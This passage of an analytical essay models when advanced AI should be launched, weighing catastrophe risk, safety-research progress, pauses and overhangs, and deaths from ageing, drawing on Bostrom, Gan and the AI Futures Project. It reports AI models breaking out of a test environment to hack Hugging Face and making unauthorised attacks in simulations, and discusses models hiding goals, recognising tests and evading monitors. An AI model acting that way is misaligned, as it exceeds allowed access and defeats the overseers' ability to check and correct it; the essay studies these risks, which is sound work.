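Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked what could keep the risk at 10 percent per century forever. A civilisation that had discovered nearly everything useful could build defences against all known threats and would no longer face surprises from new technology. The risk would stay high only if some threat had no defence, or if the defence was so expensive that nobody would pay for it. Wei Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20 percent.

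A convincing example of a threat like that would count strongly against Wei Dai's view. Among sceptics, Thorstad asks for a detailed account of how any proposed change would make risk fall quickly and steeply, and Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, asks how hard each risk is to solve and how powerful an AI would have to be to solve it. Current AI can offer early evidence, such as whether defenders gain on attackers as models improve and whether rival governments accept AI-assisted inspections.

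Averaging the possible values of f can give the wrong waiting time. Suppose AI is equally likely to remove all of the background risk or none of it. A wait of about 37 years maximises the chance of surviving the next century, as it would if f were one half. But a wait of 30 years maximises the chance of surviving the next 10,000 years, as it would if f were 1. Humanity would almost certainly not last 10,000 years if AI removed none of the risk, so the launch date matters only in the case where AI removes all of it. The best wait would still be about 30 years if that case had only a 1 percent chance. Bernard warns that such reasoning lets small probabilities of enormous value drive decisions, which some people find excessive.

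### New dangers after success

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that aligning AI would not solve every other problem. They expect advanced AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and think this would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe "for many years". AI that does what its users want can still be dangerous if those users are at war. A single large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, and a much larger industrial base could produce far more nuclear weapons. If one country were about to complete a missile defence that could block any retaliation, its rivals might attack first.

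Lasting and temporary dangers affect the launch date differently. Suppose AI removes 90 percent of the background hazard in the running example but adds a permanent new hazard of 0.04 percent a year. The net reduction is 0.05 percent a year, so the best wait is again 37 years. If AI added as much hazard as it removed, launching it would never improve humanity's chance of survival.

Suppose AI removes all of the old dangers but adds a hazard of 0.5 percent a year for its first 20 years. If this hazard were the same whenever AI arrived, the best wait would still be 30 years, but the overall chance of success would fall from 96.1 to 86.9 percent. If each year of preparation reduced the hazard by 10 percent, as with the transition risk, the best wait would be 34 years and the chance of success 95.7 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some preparation, such as agreeing to share power, is feasible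 only before the rapid progress begins.

Some tools that make extinction less likely could also make tyranny more likely. Surveillance that catches bioterrorists can also find dissidents. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who may abandon them, but an automated army could be completely loyal. If a worldwide surveillance system cut the annual hazard by 0.08 percentage points but had a 10 percent chance of creating a permanent tyranny that destroyed 90 percent of the future's value, it would take about 118 years of protection to make up for that risk.

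### More than one transition

The launch rule treats the arrival of advanced AI as a single event. In a comment on Harris's summary, Gerald Monroe, a software engineer working in AI, suggested that the risk of AI escaping human control might instead recur every century for as long as AI is much smarter than people. If this recurring risk is 5 percent per century and AI removes every other danger, a successful launch cuts the hazard from 0.1 percent a year to about 0.05 percent, and the best wait is again 37 years.

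Bernard lists several conditions for AI to end the time of perils. Aligned AI would have to stop anyone from deploying a misaligned system, and it would have to stay aligned itself through every later version. It would also have to stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Finally, it would have to deal with dangers that nobody has yet imagined, which Bernard finds the least plausible condition. Developers might also have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it safe, which would leave it less able to protect people from other threats.

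Multiplying the probabilities of all these conditions would be too pessimistic, because AI might still remove much of the background risk if one of them failed. The conditions are also probably correlated, as Bernard notes, since an AI that could prevent other catastrophes would be more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival.

The answer depends largely on whether each transition makes the next one safer. If every new generation of AI brought a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, humanity would have a 36 percent chance of getting through twenty generations. If the risk started at 5 percent but halved after each success, humanity's chance of survival would stay above 90 percent however many generations followed. Developers can look for early evidence by checking whether methods that control one generation of models still work on the next.

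### Whether progress brings the end closer

AI could also bring forward dangers that humanity would otherwise face later. Ord's essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought, raises a more general form of this problem. If every kind of progress, from science to moral norms, jumped ahead by one year, people at most future dates would be better off, provided that life generally improves over time. But humanity will end one day, and the value of the jump depends on whether it also brings that day forward.

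If humanity's end has a fixed date, such as the day an asteroid strikes, jumping ahead a year in development replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the final quality, which could be much higher. But the end might instead come when humanity reaches a certain stage, for example by inventing a weapon that destroys it. The jump then brings the end a year closer, so humanity loses a year at today's quality and gains nothing.

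Write q₀ for today's quality of life, q₁ for the final quality and m for the probability that the end moves forward with progress. The expected gain from the jump is

gain = (1 − m) × q₁ − q₀

If life at the end would be ten times as good as it is today, the jump is worthwhile unless m is above 90 percent. If it would be only one and a half times as good, the limit is 33 percent. Ord does not estimate which kind of ending is more likely, and he says he is not arguing against progress. He argues that the past benefits of progress cannot settle the question, because they do not show whether progress has also shortened humanity's future.

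The background hazard also includes both state risks and transition risks. Launching AI earlier could shorten exposure to the state risks, but it would not avoid the transition risk from a dangerous invention if AI only made that invention arrive sooner. If half of the hazard in the running example comes from such inventions, the launch rule should count only the other half, and the best wait is 37 years.

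However, AI need not speed up every field equally. Ord uses the term "differential progress" for some fields advancing faster than others. He suggests that it may be better to speed up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay scientific, technological and economic progress. By the same reasoning, AI that delivered vaccines and treaty verification before new weapons would remove more of the background risk than AI that delivered them all at once.

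## Whether extra time makes the transition safer

The running example assumes that safety work lowers the transition risk by 10 percent a year. At that rate, a 30-year wait raises the chance of success from 80 to 96 percent. If safety work achieved nothing, the same wait would lower the chance of success to 78 percent, because the background hazard would still build up. Nobody has measured the real rate, and nobody can count how often advanced AI goes wrong before it is built. The evidence consists of arguments about how time could help, guesses by informed people, and the recent record of safety research.

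### What people could do with the years

Training an AI to act as people intend may take several attempts. Anthropic describes a procedure in which developers audit a model repeatedly during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again.

Suppose each attempt to train an aligned system has an even chance of success, audits catch 80 percent of failures, and the developer has to launch the last attempt whatever the audit shows. With time for one attempt, the risk of launching a misaligned system is 50 percent. A second attempt cuts it to 30 percent and a third to 22 percent. Further attempts can't bring it below about 17 percent, because some failures pass the audit. If audits caught 99 percent of failures, the limit would be 1 percent. Extra time therefore reduces the risk much more if researchers use it to improve the audits as well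 as to repeat the training.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, expects developers to need several such restarts on the way to superintelligence. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says a few months of delay would probably be too little, and even a decade might be too short if only humans did the research. He worries most that a capable, misaligned system might hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so developers wouldn't get the quick feedback that lets engineers fix most products.

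Safer designs may also need more computing power. Kokotajlo gives the example of AI that reasons in readable text, which future developers might abandon for something faster. If the readable design needed ten times the computing power, a company in a race could hardly use it without waiting for more chips.

Governments could use the extra time to train inspectors, protect models from theft and agree on rules. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, partly for these reasons. Public understanding is still limited. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of a think tank, counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. That number has doubled about every five and a half months since early 2023, but only about three members have gone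 much further. Fewer than 1 percent of the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI mentioned the possibility of extinction or anything similar.

### From 75 percent to 40

Gan's estimate of the rate starts from two probabilities in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). In the 18-month scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which would fall to around 40 percent if outside assessors capped each company's risk. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain how hard alignment is.

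To turn them into a rate, Gan treats the capped-risk regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual pace. Development then follows the same path as before. A 75 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk is 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018, so the monthly rate of safety progress, σ, has to satisfy

0.018 + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

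This gives σ = 0.086, which means that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A year removes 64 percent.

The result depends entirely on the two judgments. If the AI Futures Project had said 60 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would give 3.6 percent a month, and 20 percent would give 14.5. Gan also attributes the whole improvement to research time, even though the regime would reduce risk in other ways, for example by rewarding companies that withdraw a misaligned model or choose a safer design.

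### Other estimates by length of delay

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has estimated the risk of AI takeover for several levels of effort to prevent it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk at 7 percent if strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work. The estimate rises to about 45 percent if a small team inside a company does what it can, which is something like today's situation, and to 75 percent if almost nobody tries. Greenblatt has since raised the figure for the cooperative plan to about 19 percent, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*.

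Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2040* scenario, also estimated how extra time would change the risk. Lifland puts the risk of takeover at 75 percent if companies race through the dangerous stage in about one year, and at 28 percent if an international deal stretches it to about six years. He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that the deal would be much safer.

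The table converts these estimates into yearly rates in the same way, ignoring any hazard from the wait itself. The last row assumes that Greenblatt's revised figure still refers to ten years. The best wait is calculated for the running example, with a 20 percent transition risk today and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

| Whose judgment | Risk without the delay | Risk with it | Extra time | Rate of safety progress, per year | Best wait |
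|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, converted by Gan | 75% | 40% | 1 year | 103% | 5 years |
| Lifland | 75% | 28% | 5 years | 29% | 14 years |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 45% | 7% | 10 years | 21% | 18 years |
| Greenblatt, revised | 45% | 19% | 10 years | 10% | 29 years |

A rate can exceed 100 percent a year because it compounds continuously. The implied rate is lower for longer delays, as one would expect if researchers solved the easiest problems first. But four guesses are too few to establish that pattern, and they aren't independent, since Greenblatt and Lifland both worked on *AI 2040* with the AI Futures Project.

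Lifland's other estimates suggest that much of the benefit comes from safety work rather than extra time. If the leading company used part of its lead for safety, the dangerous stage would take about 1.1 years instead of one, but the risk would fall from 75 to 60 percent. The five extra weeks could hardly achieve that by themselves. The international deal would also allow a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 in the race. On these figures, each doubling of safety research would remove only about 11 percent of the hazard.

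Others start from a much lower risk. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, and a forecasting group that gave a 25 percent chance of takeover by 2100. These figures don't measure how fast research reduces the risk, but they affect the decision because a smaller risk leaves less for research to remove. With a 5 percent transition risk and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile only if safety progress exceeds 1.9 percent a year. With a 75 percent transition risk and the same hazard, the threshold falls to 0.03 percent a year.

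### Whether time is neutral

One could argue that extra time would make no difference, because AI companies already leave known safety measures unused. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, gives Anthropic the highest score, 35 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice in each area would score 59 percent. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris once thought that preventing misalignment would require deep new insights, but now thinks that about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably deal with much of the problem. However, Shlegeris has become more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies will have the time or willingness to adopt.

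*The current bottleneck is political will* concludes that persuading decision-makers is more urgent than finding more measures. If that is right, adopting existing measures could remove some of the transition risk without any delay. In the running example, halving today's risk to 10 percent would shorten the best wait from 30 years to 23. But companies skip safety work partly because they are racing, so they might only be able to do it if a delay eased the race. This makes time and effort hard to separate, and an agreement to wait would be worth much more if it also required safety work.

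Someone who suspects that time is neutral may still have reason to wait. In the running example, a 30-year wait gains 16 percentage points if transition risk falls at 10 percent a year and loses 2.4 points if it doesn't fall at all. If those are the only two possibilities, waiting is better than launching now as long as the higher rate has at least a 13 percent chance of being right. With a higher background hazard of 1 percent a year, an eight-year wait gains 4 points or loses 6, so the higher rate would need at least a 60 percent chance.

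### The record of 2025 and 2026

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to catch misbehaviour. *The current bottleneck is political will* counts this among the better hopes for safety, but explains that it works only if developers do not train models to make the reasoning look good.

If a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a forbidden shortcut, the model might learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would then overestimate the progress. In the example of repeated training attempts, the lowest achievable risk would rise from 17 to 38 percent if audits caught 40 percent of failures instead of 80.

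Anthropic has acknowledged that it accidentally trained models against their written reasoning more than once, even though researchers had already identified the danger and a simple rule for avoiding it. More time might help simply by letting developers check their own procedures.

Useful methods can also be slow to spread. Constitutional classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, are among the most effective safeguards against misuse. But *The current bottleneck is political will* notes that more than a year after researchers published the method, companies still had no ready-made version to install. In such cases, extra time could lower the risk without any new discovery.

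The recent behaviour of models shows no clear improvement either. Besides the unauthorised attacks that GPT-6 Astra made in AISI's simulations, 80,000 Hours describes an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. A few incidents cannot establish a trend, and there is no common scale for measuring whether models are becoming safer overall.

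The rapid growth in capability is easier to see. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, while at Gan's rate, research takes about eight months to halve the hazard. If danger grew in proportion to task length, which is a crude assumption, safety research would be falling behind.

Waiting could still help even if safety is falling behind capability. Safety can fall behind during a race while researchers make rapid progress, because each new model brings new dangers. If a delay held capability still, the same research would start to catch up. Applying the launch rule requires knowing how fast research would lower the risk of a given system, which can't be observed directly in today's race because the systems keep changing.

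### Research that needs stronger models

A delay might also slow safety research. Some problems may appear only in models more capable than today's, and stronger models could do much of the research themselves. Kokotajlo thinks a billion trustworthy, human-level AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years. Nobody could build such AIs during a complete halt.

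*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of research notes by Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project's Thomas Larsen, says more capable models would generally speed up safety work. But it predicts that people would eventually become the bottleneck, because they would have to understand the work well enough to know it was correct. Stronger models would then add little unless researchers already had good reason to trust them.

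If development halted at today's level, safety researchers would also probably have enough to study in existing models for some years. There is little public information about why these models mostly appear well behaved, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that sometimes they are not. It is less certain that the work would carry over to much stronger models, and this affects when in development a delay would help most.

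### The overhang

A pause could make later progress more abrupt. If companies kept building data centres but could not use them to train stronger models, they would have far more computing power when training resumed. People call this accumulated capacity an overhang. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a deal to slow down collapsed, the race might restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

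The danger is that safety research, and the people overseeing it, would have less time during the final stages. Gan's model illustrates the size of the effect by assuming that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of progress. With ten times as much computing power at the restart, the 18-month path to advanced AI would take about eight months. With a hundred times as much, it would take about three, so researchers would have 15 fewer months to work before advanced AI arrives.

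A ten-year pause would give researchers 120 extra months in exchange for a shorter final climb. Even with the larger overhang, they would know more about safety by the end, unless a month of research during the pause was worth less than about an eighth of a month during the climb. The margin is smaller for a one-year pause. If computing power doubled every six months, the climb would shorten by about seven months, so a month of research during the pause would have to be worth more than 56 percent of a month during the climb for researchers to end up knowing more.

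In this model, an overhang therefore reduces the benefit of a pause but does not usually cancel it. The calculation leaves out governments' need for time to react, which could make an abrupt restart much worse. However, the restart need not be abrupt. Gan points out that after a year of growth in computing power, a company could keep to its old pace by using an eighth of its chips for capability research instead of half, and could use the rest for safety research.

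Another way to limit the overhang, proposed by the researcher Tom Davidson, is to stop building data centres while allowing better algorithms. If the deal collapsed, companies would need time to build more data centres. Kokotajlo sees the appeal but would rather stop work on algorithms and allow more data centres, because people can switch off a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. Extra chips could make AI safer under a lasting deal by making up for the inefficiency of safer designs, but they could make it more dangerous if the deal failed.

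Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* predicts slower progress in the final stages if AI doesn't automate its own research until as late as 2045, and notes that the field of AI safety would have had 20 more years to prepare. This is only weak evidence against the overhang argument. If AI arrived late because it was hard to build, progress would probably be slow at the end too, but a pause would delay AI without making it harder to build.

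Complacency is a subtler risk. Years without an accident might persuade people that AI was safe, especially if models had learned to behave well in tests. Suppose planners in the running example believe the risk is falling by 10 percent a year when it is falling by only 1 percent. After 30 years they launch, thinking the risk is 1 percent when it is almost 15. Their overall chance of success is 83 percent, which is still better than if they launched today but far below the 96 percent they expected.

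### The case for a very long halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot reliably choose what AI systems will want, because they grow the systems through training rather than designing them. They add that engineers usually learn from failures, but humanity would not survive the failure of an AI powerful enough to overcome humanity. They therefore expect that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They propose using the halt to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable researchers might eventually solve the problem.

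The case for waiting for enhanced researchers doesn't depend on present researchers making steady progress. Suppose the transition risk is 95 percent and stays there for 30 years, until enhanced researchers begin lowering it by 10 percent a year. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 76 years, which gives a 92 percent chance of success, compared with 5 percent today. Even if enhancement had only a one in a hundred chance of working, waiting 30 years to find out would be worthwhile, because launching now is so unlikely to succeed. The main disagreement is therefore over whether the risk is that high. Someone who starts at 20 percent and expects ordinary research to work has much less reason to wait for better researchers.

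The value of a halt also depends on how long it could last. Hamamoto reports that *AI 2040* is sympathetic to a shutdown and says it might be better than the plan the paper proposes. But the paper also says that even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so, with less safety progress to show for it. If enhancement meant editing embryos, the first people enhanced would still be children by then.

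Running human minds on computers might be faster. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* gives a "very low confidence" guess that this would take three to five years, but only with an enormous effort by powerful AI systems. Halting AI development at today's level would rule out that help, so a government that wanted this route would have to allow more capable AI first.

### What would change the estimate

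Researchers could measure part of the rate directly. One team could train hidden goals into a set of models, and another could try to find them without knowing what to look for. If the second team missed 40 percent of the hidden goals one year and 36 percent the next, with the same models and the same effort, the miss rate would have fallen by about 10 percent in a year. Repeating the test on each new generation of models would show whether detection methods were keeping up with capability.

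The case for waiting would be stronger if monitors kept working on new generations of models without major changes, or if researchers could predict a safety method's effect on a model before trying it. It would be weaker if models increasingly recognised tests and behaved differently in them, or if each generation needed entirely new methods. Even then, the transition risk might still be very high, so evidence that research was failing would be a reason to launch sooner only if no better approach seemed likely.

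A trial could also help separate the effect of time from the effect of effort. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a rule that companies spend 5 to 20 percent of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. If detection improved much faster after the rule took effect, delay combined with such a rule would look more valuable. If the pace barely changed, a shortage of computing power was probably not limiting the research, though a shortage of time for people to think still might be.

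## Early delay and late delay

In the running example, every year of waiting lowers the transition risk by the same proportion. But researchers may learn much more from a year studying a finished system than from a year preparing for one, so anyone who can delay for only a few years has to decide when to do so.

### A burst of progress

Bostrom (2026) divides development into two stages, before and after developers could first launch advanced AI. In the first stage, safety researchers can study weaker systems and work on theory, but they don't know which designs they will have to make safe. Bostrom assumes this work lowers the risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once the system exists, researchers can run it in confinement, raise its abilities slowly while looking for failures, and use it to help with the research. As in his example with doubled mortality, the risk then falls at 70 percent a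 year for about four months and at 25 percent for the next year, before the easier problems run out.

The risk falls by 48 percent in the first 1.3 years after the system exists. At 5 percent a year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years.

The burst matters most when time is short. Suppose humanity in the running example can delay for only five years, and safety improves by 10 percent a year except during the burst. If humanity spends all five years before the system exists, the transition risk falls from 20 percent to 12.1 percent. If it saves 1.3 of those years to study the finished system, the risk falls to 7.2 percent. With no limit on waiting, the burst matters much less. It shortens the best wait from 30 years to 25 and raises the chance of success from 96.1 to 96.6 percent.

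### Hurrying to the real system

Bostrom also considers what happens if developers can shorten the first stage. The table gives the launch dates Bostrom finds best when that stage would normally take ten years and safety improves by 5 percent a year.

| Transition risk today | Best launch date, normal pace | Best launch date, if developers can hurry |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | at once |
| 5% | 10.1 years | 3.6 months |
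| 20% | 10.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 11.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 11.3 years | 7.2 years |
| 95% | 11.3 years | 10 years |
| 99% | 11.3 years | 10.7 years |

If the risk today is 20 percent, hurrying brings the launch forward by nine years and raises the risk at launch only from 8.3 to 10.5 percent. Bostrom's model counts the interests of existing people, about a fifth of whom would die during those nine years. He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until advanced AI is possible, then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

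The advice to be swift depends on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, launching after 1.3 years gives humanity an 89.4 percent chance of success. Taking the full ten years and then pausing for 7.6 more raises that chance to 93.6 percent. The advice to slow down at the end holds on both views, unless the risk is already very low.

Bostrom thinks people have less control over the first stage, because it depends on technical difficulty and competition. He advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers.

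### A plan instead of a date

In Bostrom's testing model, unlike the cases so far, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its risk at that moment.

Before the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 40 percent. A pass lowers that average to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent, according to Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence). Passing one test therefore can't show that a system is safe, but several passes in a row are good evidence that it isn't terrible.

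The best plan is then to launch once the system has passed enough tests, and to keep working on it after failures. If advanced AI is available from the start, the average wait under this plan is 1.4 years for a system that began at 1 percent risk and 8.9 years for one that began at 99 percent.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In one version of the model, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a version with faster safety progress in later years, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Without tests, people in that version would hold back a safe system for as long as a dangerous one.

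This analysis assumes that models don't hide failures during tests. If models recognised tests and hid half of their failures, a system that passed the first test would have an average risk of 34 percent, but planners who trusted the result would believe it was 24 percent. Bostrom adds that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

### When standing still is dangerous

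Bostrom's model treats a finished system as harmless until launch, apart from a possible rise in background mortality. Gan's model includes a danger from the AI itself during a pause. This is the state risk described earlier, which Gan calls state hazard. A month of pause lowers the total risk if

m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the current model's monthly state hazard.

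A pause easily meets this condition early in Gan's 18-month scenario but not near the end. If safety research continues at its usual pace during the pause, pausing stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. That point moves to month 16.7 if the company moves its capability researchers' chips to safety work, and to month 14.8 if it uses all its chips to serve customers.

Gan's scenario contrasts most with Bostrom's at the very end, when its state hazard is about 0.6 a month. A pause of 3.6 months, the length of Bostrom's burst, would then carry a 79 percent risk of catastrophe, even with the extra chips for safety work. Bostrom's plan avoids this risk only if researchers can study the system without letting it act on the world. The OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that they always can.

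Gan also examines when a later pause would be better. If the productivity of safety research stays constant and its results remain useful, a 12-month pause with the extra chips for safety work reduces risk most at the start, from 75 to 15 percent. The start remains the best time even if stronger models gradually triple researchers' productivity. But if half of the knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best time to pause is month 9.2, which reduces the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once.

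Pausing too early therefore raises the risk by 3 percentage points in that case, but pausing too late can raise it by more. If early research does keep its value, Gan's formula gives a risk of about 24 percent for a pause at month 9.2, 9 points higher than for a pause at the start.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Gan asks when a government can guarantee both that the danger will stay below some limit and that AI will not arrive too late. In the example, the limit is a total hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. No stage of development may come more than 12 months late, because a rival might then catch up.

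Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times to reach the ceiling. With every chip assigned to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's estimated productivity, so the work takes at least 17.2 months, and the deadline allows 30. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan estimates, the work would take more than 30 months, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

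Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. For a year, the company stops advancing capability and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power has grown in the meantime, capability research needs only an eighth of the chips, which leaves the rest for safety research.

This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the estimate. At that level it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers also lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, and all of the first two years' value, because they receive nothing until month 30. Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the estimate.

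Better evidence would reduce how much customers lose under the promise. If a government could rule out productivity below Gan's estimate, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value, with the risk again at about 8 percent.

Learn-then-replay depends on early knowledge protecting much later models. If half of that knowledge became obsolete, the policy would need research to be more productive than Gan estimates. A company path that stayed exactly at the hazard ceiling for all 30 months would still carry a 77 percent risk. Learn-then-replay carries much less risk because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

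### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Such tools would be useful for either an early or a late delay, since both need a way to check that companies have slowed down.

The AI Futures Project responded with four options for the United States, starting with the simplest. The table lists them beside Gan's results for ten assumptions about how safety research works, with each rule adjusted to fit the assumption.

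| Option | The group's example | Change in catastrophe risk in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | all computing power serves customers | 21 to 68 points lower, if research chips go to safety instead |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Only older models may help with AI research | at least nine months old | from 12 points higher to 36 lower |
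| Risk ceiling, judged by outside assessors | 1% per company per month | from 24 points higher to 74 lower |

The AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best option if assessors can apply it competently. Fixed shares of computing power add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the group would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with the research. Gan's results support late delay only if stronger models or more computing power make safety research more productive, or if the danger continues after development ends. Otherwise, late delay may mostly prolong the world's exposure to dangerous models. If safety research achieved nothing, restricting AI research to older models would raise the risk by 16.8 points.

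The group would start strict limits at about the point when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile today. They think the United States could gain only about a year by acting alone. Plan A, the international deal in *AI 2040*, could gain years and perhaps decades. That would leave time for both an early delay and a late one, whereas with a single year the United States would have to choose between them.

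In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a much shorter delay that companies would repeat with each new leading model. They would wait 60 to 90 days after training the model before using it in their own AI research. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

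In a September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that the new proposal would gain much less. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, which they used, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. If all four months came as a pause at the start of Gan's scenario, the risk would fall from 75 to about 62 percent. A full year's pause would reduce it to 40 percent.

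Amodei's wait is short but well timed, because it begins when researchers first have the new model to study. At the rate of risk reduction in Bostrom's burst, a 60-day wait would remove 18 percent of the risk and a 14-day wait about 4.5 percent. But Bostrom assumes that rate for a finished advanced AI, and it may not apply to each of the models that come before it.

### The pause that never comes

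A plan to pause later may fail because nobody carries it out. The AI Futures Project warns that a government might change its mind, or that AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agree it has reached the chosen one. One reader of Bostrom's paper compared his strategy to accelerating toward a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second.

The window for starting a pause can also be short. In Gan's case where researchers become more productive but half of their early knowledge becomes obsolete, with a hazard ceiling of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause keeps the promise only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the company learns too little to protect the final models, and if it starts later, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling.

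The decision can take into account the chance that a late pause will happen. Suppose again that humanity can delay for five years in the running example. Using all five years early lowers the risk to 12.1 percent. Hurrying to the finished system and then pausing for five years would lower it to 7.2 percent, but if the pause never happened, the risk would stay at 20 percent. Hurrying is therefore better only if the pause has at least a 62 percent chance of happening. Using 3.7 years early and leaving 1.3 for later needs only a 26 percent chance of the later pause happening to be better than using all five early, because most of the delay is already complete by then.

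In Gan's scenario, a promised pause must be much more likely to happen for waiting to be worthwhile. Even when month 9.2 is the best time to pause, waiting until then is worthwhile only if the pause is at least 94 percent likely to happen.

Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. A late pause could also go on too long. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, they may keep postponing the launch. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, except under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

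A modest early delay could make a later pause more likely by giving governments practice. For this reason, the AI Futures Project's members all favour trying moderate limits now. In the running example, if humanity has already spent the 3.7 years, raising the chance of the final 1.3-year pause from 50 to 60 percent would reduce the risk as much as eight more months of early research would.

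## Deaths from ageing and disease as a cost of delay

The background hazard to humanity in the running example is 0.1 percent a year, but an individual is far more likely to die of cancer or a heart attack than in a global catastrophe. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could cure ageing and disease, delay would deprive many of these people of a much longer life. These deaths are the main harm of waiting on the person-affecting view, but they hardly affect the launch date on the impersonal view, because humanity continues despite them.

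A February 2026 paper by Bostrom focuses on this cost. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive is due to die within decades.

### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom gets his figure of 40 remaining years for the average person by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. His figure of 1,400 remaining years after a successful launch assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, or 1 in 1,400.

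If a failed launch kills everyone, launching now with a transition risk of p raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below 97.1 percent. Write m₀ for the yearly risk of death before the launch, m₁ for the risk after a success, and q₀ and q₁ for the quality of life before and after. The general condition is

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after a success were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 percent.

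This result compares launching now only with never launching, so it doesn't show that launching now is better than launching later. Similarly, a patient who would choose a dangerous operation over no operation might still do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

### How long an individual should wait

If the launch comes at time t, a person's life expectancy is

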